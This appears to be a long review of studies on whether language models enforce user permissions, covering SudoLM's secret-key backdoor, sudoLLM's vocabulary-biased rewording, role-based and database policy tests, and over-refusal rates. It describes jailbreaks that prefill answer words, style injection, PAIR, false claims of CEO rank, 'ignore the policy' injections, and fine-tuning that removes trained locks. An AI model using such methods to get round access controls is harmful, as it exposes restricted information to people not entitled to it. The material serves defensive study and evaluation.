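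Hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the prompt made this kind of error more common in GPT-5-mini, whose violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. When it couldn't see the column it needed, it often built a query from what remained, and it guessed the names of real hidden columns about twice as often as before. The weaker DeepSeek coding model's violation rate fell from 49.9% to 40.1%. Hiding the structure of a database therefore makes a model that ignores the policy less likely to query forbidden data, but it also removes the information that would have led a more careful model to refuse.

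Fei and colleagues also report that violations rise with the difficulty of the question, which they attribute to models prioritizing the SQL over the rules when the task is harder. For the stronger models, there is a simpler explanation. Hard questions touch more columns, so the policy forbids more of them. On BIRD, the violation rate of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which refuses nothing, rises from 61% on simple questions to 81% on the hardest. GPT-5's rate rises from 9.4% to 13.3%, but as a share of Qwen's rate it barely changes, from 15% to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share falls from 12% to 10%. The DeepSeek coding model does get worse, with its share rising from 73% to 86%. The reported rise in violations with the number of tables a query joins may have the same cause.

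Adding examples to the prompt helped little here either. On LiveSQLBench, Gemma 3 27B improved slightly, the DeepSeek coding model got worse, and GPT-5-mini stayed about the same.

### When the request is already spelled out

The best results come from a test that leaves the model less to work out. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models as reviewers that approve or block an agent's actions. In each of 50 scenarios, the policy and the action (such as a refund of a given amount) stay fixed, and only the evidence of permission changes. Each scenario has four versions, two in which the action is permitted and two in which it is forbidden, so a reviewer that always approves or always blocks gets half of them wrong. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 versions and disagreed on 14, which gives some idea of how ambiguous even a carefully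 written policy can be.

Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, was right on all 160 versions in the test set. The researchers then gave it 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two conventional programs that evaluate access policies and give definite answers. It was right on 99.1%, with one wrong approval among 448 forbidden requests and ten wrong refusals among 767 allowed ones. In the wrong approval, the model let Bob view a folder that contained a document he owned.

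The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, or 58%. Size may not explain the whole difference, since the larger model reasoned before answering and the smaller one did not. Uppala found a similarly wide spread among three models given a list of permitted tools, and general capability did not predict which models would follow the list.

Qwen3.5-27B is newer than the models in the database tests, but its task was also easier. Each request named the user, the action and the resource, whereas to handle the clerk's question about the patient in bed 12, a model has to infer what the answer requires and also write the answer. The near-perfect score is good evidence that a mid-sized open model can compare a stated request with a stated policy, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a question like the clerk's.

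Jing and colleagues also show that a broken reviewer can look strict. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B to give its decision in a structured format, with the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence, its output was unusable for 117 to 124 of the 160 inputs. The system blocks an action whenever it cannot read the decision. In one run it blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but the model had actually refused only 22 of them, and the system allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful actions. Forcing the output into a valid format raised the number of lawful actions allowed to 71, and the system still blocked every forbidden one.

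Adding a second reviewer to Qwen3.5-27B would not have been worthwhile. If GPT-OSS Safeguard, an open OpenAI model for applying written policies, had checked every approval, it would have eliminated the single wrong one but caused 171 more lawful requests to fail.

Nearly all of these experiments test models on one request at a time. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models guard resources such as a salary database while several people, only some of whom had permission, made requests. Across 26 models, privacy violations increased as the conversation went on. The scenarios include false claims of authority along with honest requests, so the increase may partly reflect attacks.

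No published test of permissions written in prompts appears to cover the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. The most capable closed models with named results on the database tests are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) reuses the two-rule company test, but the most capable OpenAI model it covers is GPT-5 nano. Today's frontier models would very likely match Qwen3.5-27B when the request is spelled out, but how often they would give the clerk the patient's summary is unknown.

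## Training a model to respond to a credential

An operator who can fine-tune a model can supplement instructions with credential-conditioned training, which teaches the model to answer or refuse according to a credential in its input. Klisura and colleagues fine-tuned database models this way. The models did very well on databases like those in their training data and much worse on others.

SudoLM and sudoLLM are two separate systems that use this kind of training to control access to parametric knowledge, which is stored in a model's weights. Suppose a hospital wants its assistant to explain drug doses to clinicians but not to visitors. The assistant learned this information in training, so the hospital can't withhold it by restricting access to a database. SudoLM would give clinicians a secret key. sudoLLM would reword every question so that the choice of words indicates whether the user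 is a clinician or a visitor.

### SudoLM's key and training pairs

Ordinary safety training blocks a subject for everyone, including people qualified to handle it. Liu and colleagues considered two simpler ways to avoid this. Training and maintaining a separate model for each group would multiply the work. They argue that filtering the output of one shared model would often leave nothing suitable to show the user, because a model that doesn't account for authorisation mixes public and privileged knowledge in the same response.

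They make the key by picking ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary and decoding them into text. The key they print is a jumble of word fragments in several languages. Because it means nothing, it should not change the meaning of the question, and users are very unlikely to type it by accident.

Each training question comes with a detailed answer and a refusal, and the training data specify which of the two the model should prefer:

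| Question | Key present? | Preferred response | Rejected response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privileged | yes | detailed answer | refusal |
| Privileged | no | refusal | detailed answer |
| Public | no | detailed answer | refusal |

Whether the key appears in the system prompt or the user's message matters. In one published example, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model received the key in the user's message. It ignored the medical question and tried to decipher the key as a mixture of Spanish, German, Russian and English.

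### What the loss rewards

SudoLM uses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate model to score them. Let $f_\theta$ be the model in training and $f_{ref}$ a frozen copy of it from before this stage. For a privileged question $x$ with the key $\lambda$, let $R_\lambda(y)$ be the probability that $f_\theta$ gives to a response $y$, divided by the probability that $f_{ref}$ gives to it. With a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

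$$\mathcal{L}_{priv} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{R_\lambda(y_w)}{R_\lambda(y_l)}\right)$$

A response's ratio rises above 1 as training makes that response more likely. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the expression in brackets into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes the detailed answer ten times as likely as before and the refusal a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

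The loss for public questions, $\mathcal{L}_{pub}$, has the same form without the key, and the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SUDO} = \mathcal{L}_{priv} + \mathcal{L}_{pub}$$

This objective has a gap. In both terms the preferred response is the detailed answer, so nothing in it rewards a refusal, and a model could minimise it by answering everyone. The second row of the table is missing. Liu and colleagues supply it in their account of how they built the training data, where they write that without the key the preferred response to a privileged question "should be a refusal". The missing term is presumably

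$$\mathcal{L}_{refuse} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{R_0(y_{refusal})}{R_0(y_{answer})}\right)$$

for privileged questions, where $R_0$ is the same ratio without the key. Anyone who implemented the printed objective literally would get a model with no lock.

Liu and colleagues designed the key in SudoLM as a backdoor trigger. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern. Attackers can plant one by slipping examples of it into the training data, but in SudoLM the model's owner plants it so that the key triggers a helpful answer. The restriction is not absolute, because the key only makes a detailed answer more likely, and the medical knowledge stays in the weights either way.

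### How well the key works

The first test restricted access to medical knowledge. Liu and colleagues took the privileged questions from about 7,320 exchanges on an online medical forum, keeping a fifth of the exchanges for testing, and had GPT-4 write 1,000 public questions on other subjects. For the second test, they taught the models facts about 200 fictional authors, then restricted access to the facts about 20 of them. Because these facts were invented, a correct answer must come from the fine-tuning.

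They report accuracy, precision and recall, counting a detailed answer as the positive outcome. They also report the scores of a model that answers everything, which reveal what share of the test requests were forbidden (40% for medicine and one in eleven for the authors). Together these give the error rates:

| Base model | Medicine: false permits | Medicine: over-refusals | Authors: false permits | Authors: over-refusals |
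| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8% | 0% | 17% | 3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.5% | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Control over medical questions is close to perfect, but the test was easy because the model only had to notice whether the key was there and tell a patient's question from one unrelated to medicine. Telling 20 invented authors from 180 others is harder, and two of the three models leaked a noticeable share of the restricted facts. These leaks barely lower the published scores because so few of the requests were forbidden. Llama 3's F1 on the author test is 97.1, but a model that answered every request would score 95.2.

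Locking the model barely reduced its performance for users with the key. GPT-4 rated the locked Llama 3's medical answers at 92.5 with the key, compared with 91.8 for a version with ordinary medical fine-tuning and no lock. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, the locked medical model scored 63.9 with or without the key, down from 65.2 for the original model.

Liu and colleagues also tested ten random wrong keys of each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens), giving them to each model with privileged questions. The models refused every time, and Liu and colleagues conclude that only an exact match works. The test does not show this, because all 30 keys were almost certainly wrong in every position. Nobody tried a key with nine correct tokens out of ten, and a backdoor, unlike a password, can respond to a partial match. If one correct token were enough, an attacker would have to try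 at most the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, rather than the $10^{45}$ possible keys.

The perfect refusal rate for wrong keys is also hard to reconcile with the table. Liu and colleagues report it for questions about the invented authors too, but Llama 2 7B answered about 17% of the privileged questions in that set when given no key. A string of random tokens may make the model more likely to refuse, or the wrong-key test may have used fewer or easier questions.

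SudoLM has a single fixed key and two levels of access, whereas *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) gives each of three roles (general, code and maths) its own key. It trains on every example twice, once with the role's key and the correct answer, and once with no key and a fixed "blocked" marker. SudoLM's printed loss leaves out these pairs. Each question still appears only with its own key or with none, so the pairs don't include a user with a maths key who asks about code. SudoLM has no such users either, and the version that Li and colleagues retrained with permission labels did badly on their requests.

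### sudoLLM's signal in the wording

Saha and colleagues object to SudoLM because one leaked key ruins the model. Their own system, sudoLLM, gives users nothing to leak except their ordinary login details. It divides them into trusted experts and laypeople, and handles each question in four steps:

1. The application authenticates the user and looks up the user's group.
2. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rewrites the question using a vocabulary that favours certain words for that group.
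3. The main model, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini, receives the rewritten question.
4. Having learned the two vocabularies in fine-tuning, it answers the question or refuses.

To create the vocabularies, Saha and colleagues set aside the tokens that make up the 500 most common English words, along with word fragments and special tokens, for both groups to use. They then split the tokens of less common words at random into two halves of about 20,700 each. Let $V_x$ be the shared tokens plus group $x$'s half. Whenever the small model chooses the next token, the software adjusts the score, or logit, of every candidate $w$:

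$$\ell_x(w) = \begin{cases} \ell_{LM}(w) & \text{if } w \in V_x \\ \ell_{LM}(w) - k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad P_x = \text{softmax}(\ell_x)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With $k = 10$, the value used in the experiments, a token from the other group's half becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the permitted ones. Suppose the small model would otherwise choose "necessary" with probability 0.6 and "essential" with probability 0.4, and that "necessary" is only in the laypeople's half and "essential" only in the experts' half. It will now choose "essential" more than 99.9% of the time for an expert and "necessary" almost always for a layperson.

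One of the published examples is a physics question. The expert's version reads "Which property is essential for both paramagnetic and ferromagnetic materials?" and the layperson's reads "Which property is necessary for both paramagnetism and ferromagnetism?" A human reader would see no difference in meaning. OpenAI's o1 got 88.6% of exam questions right in the experts' wording and 88.3% in the laypeople's, compared with 89.2% in the original wording, so the rewording lowered its accuracy only slightly.

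The fine-tuning data contained 2,000 medical questions from a patient forum, 2,000 legal questions from Law Stack Exchange and 2,000 trivia questions. Each question appeared in both wordings. The correct response was to refuse the layperson's medical and legal questions and to answer everything else, including all of the expert's questions.

### Instructions, ordinary fine-tuning and biased fine-tuning

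Saha and colleagues compared this method with two others. The first only gave the model instructions. The second, which they call vanilla fine-tuning, trained it on the same questions in their original wording. The table shows the percentage of a layperson's medical and legal questions that each model refused. The policy forbids all of these questions, so the false permit rate is 100% minus the refusal rate.

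| Test questions | GPT-4o, instructions | GPT-4o, ordinary tuning | GPT-4o, biased tuning | GPT-4.1-mini, instructions | GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary tuning | GPT-4.1-mini, biased tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient forum (source of training data) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Law Stack Exchange (source of training data) | 96.4% | 100% | 100% | 23.2% | 100% | 100% |
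| MedQA (medical exams) | 69.6% | 1.0% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 63.8% |
| MMLU, medical | 63.6% | 18.4% | 100% | 25.4% | 0.6% | 56.6% |
| LegalBench | 46.8% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 98.0% |
| MMLU, legal | 95.2% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 87.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked perfectly on new questions from the two forums, but on MedQA it cut GPT-4o's refusal rate for forbidden questions from 69.6% to 1.0%. The rate fell in seven of the eight comparisons on unfamiliar collections, all except GPT-4.1-mini on LegalBench.

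According to the appendix, the instructed model and the ordinarily fine-tuned model received the same system prompt, which sets out the rules for both users and ends with the credential, a line that names the current user. The fine-tuned model was therefore told who was asking, and the two models differed only in their training. This shows that training a model to follow a permission can generalise worse than telling it the rule.

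The training data suggest why. The questions that the models learned to refuse were all forum posts, often long and informal. The short factual questions were all trivia, which the models learned to answer for everyone. An exam question with a one-line answer resembles the trivia more closely, so the models may have learned to refuse laypeople's forum posts instead of learning the intended rule, which was to refuse their medical and legal questions. The exam prompts also included three solved examples, and the one that Saha and colleagues print includes an instruction to give only the correct option, which conflicts with refusing.

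The advantage of biased fine-tuning is harder to interpret because its system prompt was different. As printed, the prompt includes a worked example of a refusal and a rule, absent from the other two methods' prompt, to refuse a layperson's multiple-choice questions about medicine or law. MedQA and MMLU consist of multiple-choice questions, so the rise in GPT-4o's refusal rate on MedQA from 1.0% to 100% could come from the rewording, the extra rule, the example or some combination. LegalBench gives somewhat better evidence for the rewording. Biased fine-tuning raised refusals there from 36.8% to 100%, and the published sample is a yes-or-no question that the extra rule does not obviously cover. Testing all three models with the same prompt would show whether the rewording made the difference.

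Saha and colleagues say that biased fine-tuning "fails closed", meaning that the model refuses when in doubt. That fits GPT-4o, but GPT-4.1-mini still answered 36% of the forbidden questions on MedQA and 43% on the medical part of MMLU, even with the extra rule. The caution also affects experts. GPT-4o with biased fine-tuning answered only 84.8% of their LegalBench questions, whereas the other two versions answered all of them. Across the six medical and legal collections, the average loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning was 3.8 percentage points.

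### The jailbreak test

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model answer a request it has learned to refuse. The attack here exploits the fact that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a response. If the model seems to have already started answering, it is more likely to continue.

Saha and colleagues took a real answer to each forbidden question, which they got by asking as the expert, and placed its first few words in the conversation as though the model had already said them to the layperson. The layperson then apologised for the interruption and asked the model to continue. The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that the model did not refuse:

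| Words of the answer supplied | GPT-4o, instructions | GPT-4o, ordinary tuning | GPT-4o, biased tuning | GPT-4.1-mini, instructions | GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary tuning | GPT-4.1-mini, biased tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6.6% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 59.7% | 67.8% | 44.2% |
| 25 | 10.3% | 15.4% | 0.4% | 72.2% | 86.0% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 21.0% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 91.9% | 82.7% | 23.3% |

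Biased fine-tuning made GPT-4o almost immune to this attack but helped GPT-4.1-mini much less. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models refused every forbidden question from these two forums when there was no attack, but an attack that supplied five words got GPT-4.1-mini to answer two thirds of the time.

The figures for GPT-4.1-mini with instructions alone overstate the effect of the attack. With no attack, that model answered 12.6% of the forbidden questions from the patient forum and 76.8% of those from Law Stack Exchange, an average of about 45%. The success rate of 59.7% with five supplied words is about 15 points above that average.

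All the test questions came from the same two forums as the training data, so the test does not show whether the protection holds for unfamiliar kinds of question. It also covers only one attack, which requires inserting text into the model's side of the conversation. A visitor using the hospital's chat window could not do this if the application kept its own record of what the model had said. However, the test made the attack easier by supplying the start of a real answer, since an attacker would normally have to search for an opening that works.

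When Saha and colleagues repeated the 25-word attack on the biased GPT-4o with the question in the expert's wording, the attack's success rate rose from 0.4% to 93.3%. This suggests that the model did learn to use the vocabulary. The evidence is weaker because they don't state whether the line naming the current user still named the layperson.

A layperson who knew the two vocabularies could try to write like an expert. sudoLLM has two defences against this. A detector can calculate how probable the wording is under each vocabulary and flag a question that does not match the user's group. It identified the right group about 94% of the time. The small model also rewrites the question in the layperson's vocabulary before the main model receives it. On the medical part of MMLU, the attack reduced refusals from 100% to 80.2% when rewriting was the only defence, and adding the detector raised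 them to 91.0%. Saha and colleagues conclude that such an attacker cannot get past the system, but about one attempt in eleven on those questions still succeeded with both defences in place.

### Removing a trained lock by further fine-tuning

Both systems leave the restricted knowledge in the model and train it to withhold that knowledge from some users. Further fine-tuning can often undo this training, even without the key. It only has to make the model likely to answer again, because the model already has the medical knowledge. For SudoLM, fine-tuning on privileged questions with detailed answers and no key would directly counteract the pairs that taught the model to refuse.

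*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies this kind of unlocking in models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. It fine-tunes the models without the password to see how much of the ability comes back. The aim is to help developers and auditors find abilities that a model might be hiding, so recovering the ability counts as a success, though it would be a failure for a hospital that uses the lock to control access.

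Only someone who can change the model's weights can do this, which rules out a user with only a chat window. But if the owner publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can try. With sudoLLM, an outsider who reached the main model directly could also skip the rewriting step, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their method adds no security in that case.

The operator could also weaken the lock by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model's ordinary safety training, and a learned permission may be just as fragile. If the hospital fine-tuned its assistant again to improve its discharge letters, it would need to repeat its permission tests before letting visitors use the new version. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Saha and colleagues tested whether their models' refusals survive further training.

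## When a user's permission is valid but does not cover the request

SudoLM and sudoLLM each divide users into two groups, so their tests never included a user with a valid permission for the wrong subject. The office clerk and the medical student who ask for the patient summary are both users of this kind. Models wrongly permit many more requests from such users than from users with no permission.

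### Recognition and comparison

Li and colleagues test permissions on WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and label each question Biology, Chemistry or Cyber-Security. Suppose a user cleared only for biology asks, "How does a polymorphic virus change its code to avoid detection?" To refuse correctly, the model has to do three things:

1. Work out that the question is about computer viruses and so requires the Cyber-Security label.
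2. Find the user's label, which is Biology.
3. Compare the two and notice that the user lacks the required label.

If the user has only the public label, the model can refuse without classifying the question, because every question in the collection is restricted. Refusing a user with a nonsense label is just as easy in principle, because in both cases the model only has to recognise a bad credential.

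A model can also skip the comparison and answer anyone who has a real label:

| User's label | Label the question requires | Correct response | Response if any real label is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber-Security | Cyber-Security | answer | answer |
| Biology | Cyber-Security | refusal | answer |
| public | Cyber-Security | refusal | refusal |

This shortcut fails only for mismatched users. A test without such users would give it a perfect score, and training on data without them would not correct it.

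Misjudging a question's subject does much less damage than failing to compare that subject with the user's permission. Suppose there are three subjects, and a model identifies the right one 90% of the time, splits its errors evenly between the other two, and always compares the subject with the permission correctly. It would wrongly answer 5% of questions outside the user's permission, because it would mistake their subject for the permitted one, and wrongly refuse 10% of questions within it. A model that wrongly answers most questions outside the user's permission is probably not making the comparison.

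With three labels, a model could memorise the six mismatched pairs of user label and question label. Li and colleagues' version of MMLU has 57 labels and so 3,192 such pairs. Their largest set, COVID-QA, has 1,234 labels and about 1.5 million pairs, but only 1,252 training examples. To do well on COVID-QA, a model has to learn to compare the two labels.

Models have a similar difficulty with two-hop questions, such as "Who is the teacher of A's father?" *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that models can know both facts and still fail to combine them. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data. The parallel is inexact because, in a permission check, the model reads the user's label in the prompt instead of recalling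 it from memory.

### Twenty roles and three kinds of bad credential

Almheiri and colleagues tested mismatched, invented and corrupted roles side by side. Their fictional organisation has two versions, each with 20 roles. In the flat version, 19 employees report directly to the chief executive. In the layered version, four managers report to the chief executive, and each manager has three or four staff and inherits their permissions.

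For the synthetic set, GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions and answers to suit each role's job. For the repurposed set, the researchers grouped similar texts from a public collection of instructions and assigned the groups to roles. The resulting rules can be arbitrary. In one published example, a marketing associate may ask which train is the fastest in the world, but the human resources manager may not. Nobody could guess that rule from the job titles, so a model can only learn it from examples. Klisura and colleagues also criticise the study's datasets as small and simplified.

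Each training question appeared with four roles. The lowest authorised role and its manager were allowed to see the answer. The two roles without permission were a subordinate, or someone from another branch if there was no subordinate, and an invented role from outside the organisation. The models trained on mismatched and invented roles but never on corrupted ones.

The researchers compared three approaches, with six models for each:

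- Small text classifiers of the BERT family read the question and the role, then output a decision.
- Language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, learned to output "True" or "False".
- The same language models learned to answer the question or refuse it directly.

Each test set had 500 allowed requests, along with 300 from mismatched roles, 100 from invented roles and 100 from corrupted roles. The table gives the average refusal rate across the six models. The last column is the over-refusal rate.

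| Approach | Questions | Invented roles | Mismatched roles | Corrupted roles | Authorised roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifiers | repurposed | 98% | 65% | 46% | 5% |
| Text classifiers | synthetic | 100% | 54% | 49% | 5% |
| Language models that classify | repurposed | 100% | 75% | 48% | 7% |
| Language models that classify | synthetic | 100% | 71% | 42% | 2% |
| Language models that answer | repurposed | 99% | 73% | 60% | 20% |
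| Language models that answer | synthetic | 89% | 60% | 53% | 10% |

The models refused invented roles almost every time. The main exceptions were two Gemma models that answered directly and refused only about 76% of these roles on the synthetic questions. The language models refused mismatched roles about 70% of the time on average.

RoBERTa Large, a text classifier, seems to have learned which roles exist but little about what each may see. On the synthetic questions, it refused 99.5% of requests from invented roles but only 22% of those from valid roles that did not cover the request.

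Models did worst on corrupted roles, but those are a different problem. A model that reads "01.02" as "1.2" may apply the rule for role 1.2 correctly and still fail the test, which requires it to reject the malformed name. Conventional code would catch the malformed name but not a mismatched user, whose role is valid.

Another experiment in the study suggests that the models could classify requests well enough when the role didn't matter. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B to refuse subjects that were off limits to everyone, such as weapons and politics, and it refused more than 99% of new questions on them. So small models can learn to recognize a bad role or a forbidden subject almost perfectly, yet they often fail when the right decision depends on the role and the subject together. However, questions about weapons are easier to recognize than questions that belong to one department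 and not another.

The 70% average also combines very different results from the two organisations. On the synthetic questions, the language models used as classifiers wrongly approved about 9% of mismatched requests in the flat organisation and 49% in the layered one. For Gemma 3 4B, the rates were 4% and 51%. This is probably because a sales manager's questions resemble those of the sales staff, so the model has to learn who ranks above whom as well as which department a question belongs to. On the repurposed questions, the rates were much closer, at 23% in the flat organisation and 26% in the layered one. Most real organisations have layers, so the layered organisation's higher rate is probably the better guide for an operator.

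### Numbers, titles and false claims of rank

The researchers also compared their three ways of writing a role (a number, a job title and a full chain of titles). They used ModernBERT Base, a text classifier, and Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained both to classify and to answer.

The paper contradicts itself on corrupted roles. The text says numbers are less robust to corruption, while the caption of the accompanying figure says they give the best defence. The detailed results support the caption, since models refused 51% of corrupted numbers and 27% of corrupted job titles. Misspelt titles may get through more often because they are still readable. The paper gives no reliable figure for the full chain of titles. The table for the full chain exactly repeats the job-title results for mismatched, corrupted and invented roles, and these results don't agree with the false permit rates printed beside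 them.

For mismatched roles, the false permit rate is similar with numbers (26.2%) and job titles (24.6%). The paper also reports a larger gap, 26.2% against 18.8%, but the lower figure for titles includes invented roles, which are much easier for models to refuse. Titles have a clearer advantage for authorised users, since models wrongly refused 5% of them with titles and 9% with numbers.

A separate test of prompt injection added misleading text to forbidden requests. Users claimed to be the chief executive, typed a fake "Position:" line, or told the model to ignore the policy. Llama 3.2 3B, trained to classify, refused 70% of these requests. After training on similar attacks, it refused 87%. On the repurposed questions, its refusal rate rose from 71% to 98% in the flat organisation but only from 69% to 70% in the layered one.

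The false claims had some effect, but most of the forbidden requests that succeeded would probably have succeeded without them. The same model refused only about 76% of mismatched requests when nobody was attacking it, so the 70% does not by itself show how well the attacks worked. On synthetic questions in the layered organisation, the model refused about half with or without the attacks.

### SudoLM with permission labels

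Li and colleagues found a much more extreme version of this pattern when they retrained SudoLM to use permission labels instead of a secret key. The table shows the percentage of forbidden WMDP requests that the retrained model did not refuse, first for mismatched users and then for public users.

| Attack | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0 / 3.7 | 78.6 / 9.3 | 98.5 / 17.8 |
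| Prefix injection | 100.0 / 3.3 | 79.2 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| Style injection | 100.0 / 99.9 | 51.4 / 7.9 | 98.1 / 66.1 |
| Five persuasive rewrites (range) | 99.9–100.0 / 0.0–0.3 | 48.0–72.4 / 1.5–4.9 | 97.2–98.5 / 0.1–1.8 |
| PAIR | 6.4 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 12.5 / 3.0 |

Without any attack, the three models failed to refuse 79% to 100% of mismatched requests, compared with 4% to 18% of public requests. This is close to what the shortcut would produce. The models had apparently learned to distinguish a public label from a real one, and they answered most users who had a real one.

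Attacks barely raised the models' rates for mismatched users. The largest increase was half a percentage point, for Llama under prefix injection, which asks for a particular opening or tone. Many attacks made the models refuse more. PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request to get past the refusal, cut Qwen's rate from 100% to 6%, so a user cleared for biology would have had much more success asking a cybersecurity question plainly. The rewritten requests may have been unlike those the models had learned to answer, but Li and colleagues do not investigate the drop.

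Style injection, which restricts the words or grammar the model may use, was the only attack that clearly defeated a control that had been working. It raised the rate for public users from 4% to almost 100% on Qwen and from 18% to 66% on Mistral.

These figures do not settle how well SudoLM itself works. Its design has only one key and two levels of access, so Li and colleagues tested it on a task it was not built for. They also do not say whether its training data included mismatched users. If the data contained only matched and public cases, as in the original design, the shortcut would have produced the correct response to every training example.

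The training settings also raise doubt about the comparison. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. Li and colleagues trained SudoLM at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and their own method at $1 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 20 times higher. They searched for the best rate for each method, and preference training usually needs a lower rate than ordinary fine-tuning, so the gap alone doesn't make the comparison unfair. But when they trained Llama 3 8B with their own method at $1 \times 10^{-5}$, still twice SudoLM's rate, the model could not distinguish the three authorisation states and only guessed at answers.

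The retrained SudoLM also answered poorly when the user's permission covered the question. For these matched users, its accuracy on WMDP was 29% on Qwen, 24% on Llama and 35% on Mistral, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Llama had scored 48% before the training. The two figures for Qwen suggest that it answered every mismatched question and usually got the answer wrong. Failing to refuse is still a failure of access control, but many of the answers these models gave were probably wrong.

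Li and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if it contained the word "Sorry", and they required the refusals in their training data to start with that word. Eight of the ten original SudoLM refusals that Liu and colleagues list for questions about invented authors use other words, such as "Unfortunately" or "I apologize". If the retrained models had learned refusals like those, the scoring would have missed many of them.

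The scoring cannot easily explain the main result, though. Under the same scoring, the same models refused at least 82% of public requests, so they did say "Sorry" when they refused. For the scoring to explain the result, they would have had to word their refusals differently only for mismatched users. The scoring more plausibly explains part of the style injection result, because a rule about which words to use could remove "Sorry" from a refusal.

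The retest is therefore good evidence that training a model to detect a credential does not automatically teach it to compare one label with another. It is much weaker evidence about how well SudoLM's training method would handle mismatches with suitable data and a higher learning rate.

### Where matched and mismatched cases overlap

Li and colleagues looked for the same problem inside a model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no permission training, WMDP questions in the matched, mismatched and public states. For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the text so far) at the last token in the final layer. They then reduced each hidden state to two dimensions and plotted it.

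The public cases form separate clusters in the plot, but the matched and mismatched cases largely overlap. Li and colleagues conclude that the untrained model detects the format of a permission label but not whether the label covers the question.

The overlap is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Whether a case is matched depends on the relation between two labels, and a plot can hide that relation even when the model has all the information. If the points clustered by the user's label, for example, the Biology cluster would contain biology questions, which are matched, and chemistry and cybersecurity questions, which are not. Matched and mismatched points would overlap in the other two clusters as well. Clustering by the subject of the question would have the same effect. A better test would be whether a simple classifier trained on the full hidden states could identify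 the mismatched cases.

Li and colleagues' own trained model also has overlapping states at the end of the prompt, but it still goes on to refuse mismatched users. Overlap at that position therefore doesn't mean that a model will fail.

Even in models that have not been trained to enforce permissions, the hidden states differ according to which permission the prompt contains. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B the same questions under the permissions of different company departments. The hidden states in a middle layer formed a distinct cluster for each department. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found similar clusters in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B when the system prompt gave different levels of access. A few directions accounted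 for most of the change that a permission caused. In Qwen2.5 7B, 13 of the 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of it.

These results are compatible with the overlap in Li and colleagues' plot. Both experiments kept the question fixed and changed the permission, so they show that the model encodes who the user is, but not that it determines whether that user's permission covers the question. Some separation is expected because the prompts contained different words.

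### Larger and newer models

Nearly all the evidence on mismatches comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer that had to decide without writing out their reasoning first. Qwen3.5-27B was almost perfect in Jing and colleagues' tests, but it is larger, reasoned before deciding, and did not have to infer what each request required.

There is indirect evidence that some larger models are also more careful with strangers than with colleagues who have no right to the information. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) had office agents search emails and documents and then write to someone on a user's behalf. In each task, the agent found four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. GPT-5 disclosed 4% of the sensitive items when the recipient was outside the company, 18% when the recipient was a peer and 14% when the recipient was a superior. GPT-4.1 disclosed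 2%, 17% and 21%.

An outsider loosely resembles a public user, and a colleague a mismatched one. But the prompts contained no credentials, so the agents had to judge from workplace norms what each recipient should see. Each type of recipient also had only about 25 tasks, and the pattern did not hold for every model. GPT-4o disclosed slightly more to outsiders (10%) than to peers (7%).

The newest models may behave quite differently. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) studied agents whose software permissions were broader than their assignments. Two copies of a model each managed their own software release or security incident. A written record listed the resources each agent was responsible for, but the software also let it interfere with the other agent's work. This resembles a mismatch, because each agent had a real assignment that did not cover such interference.

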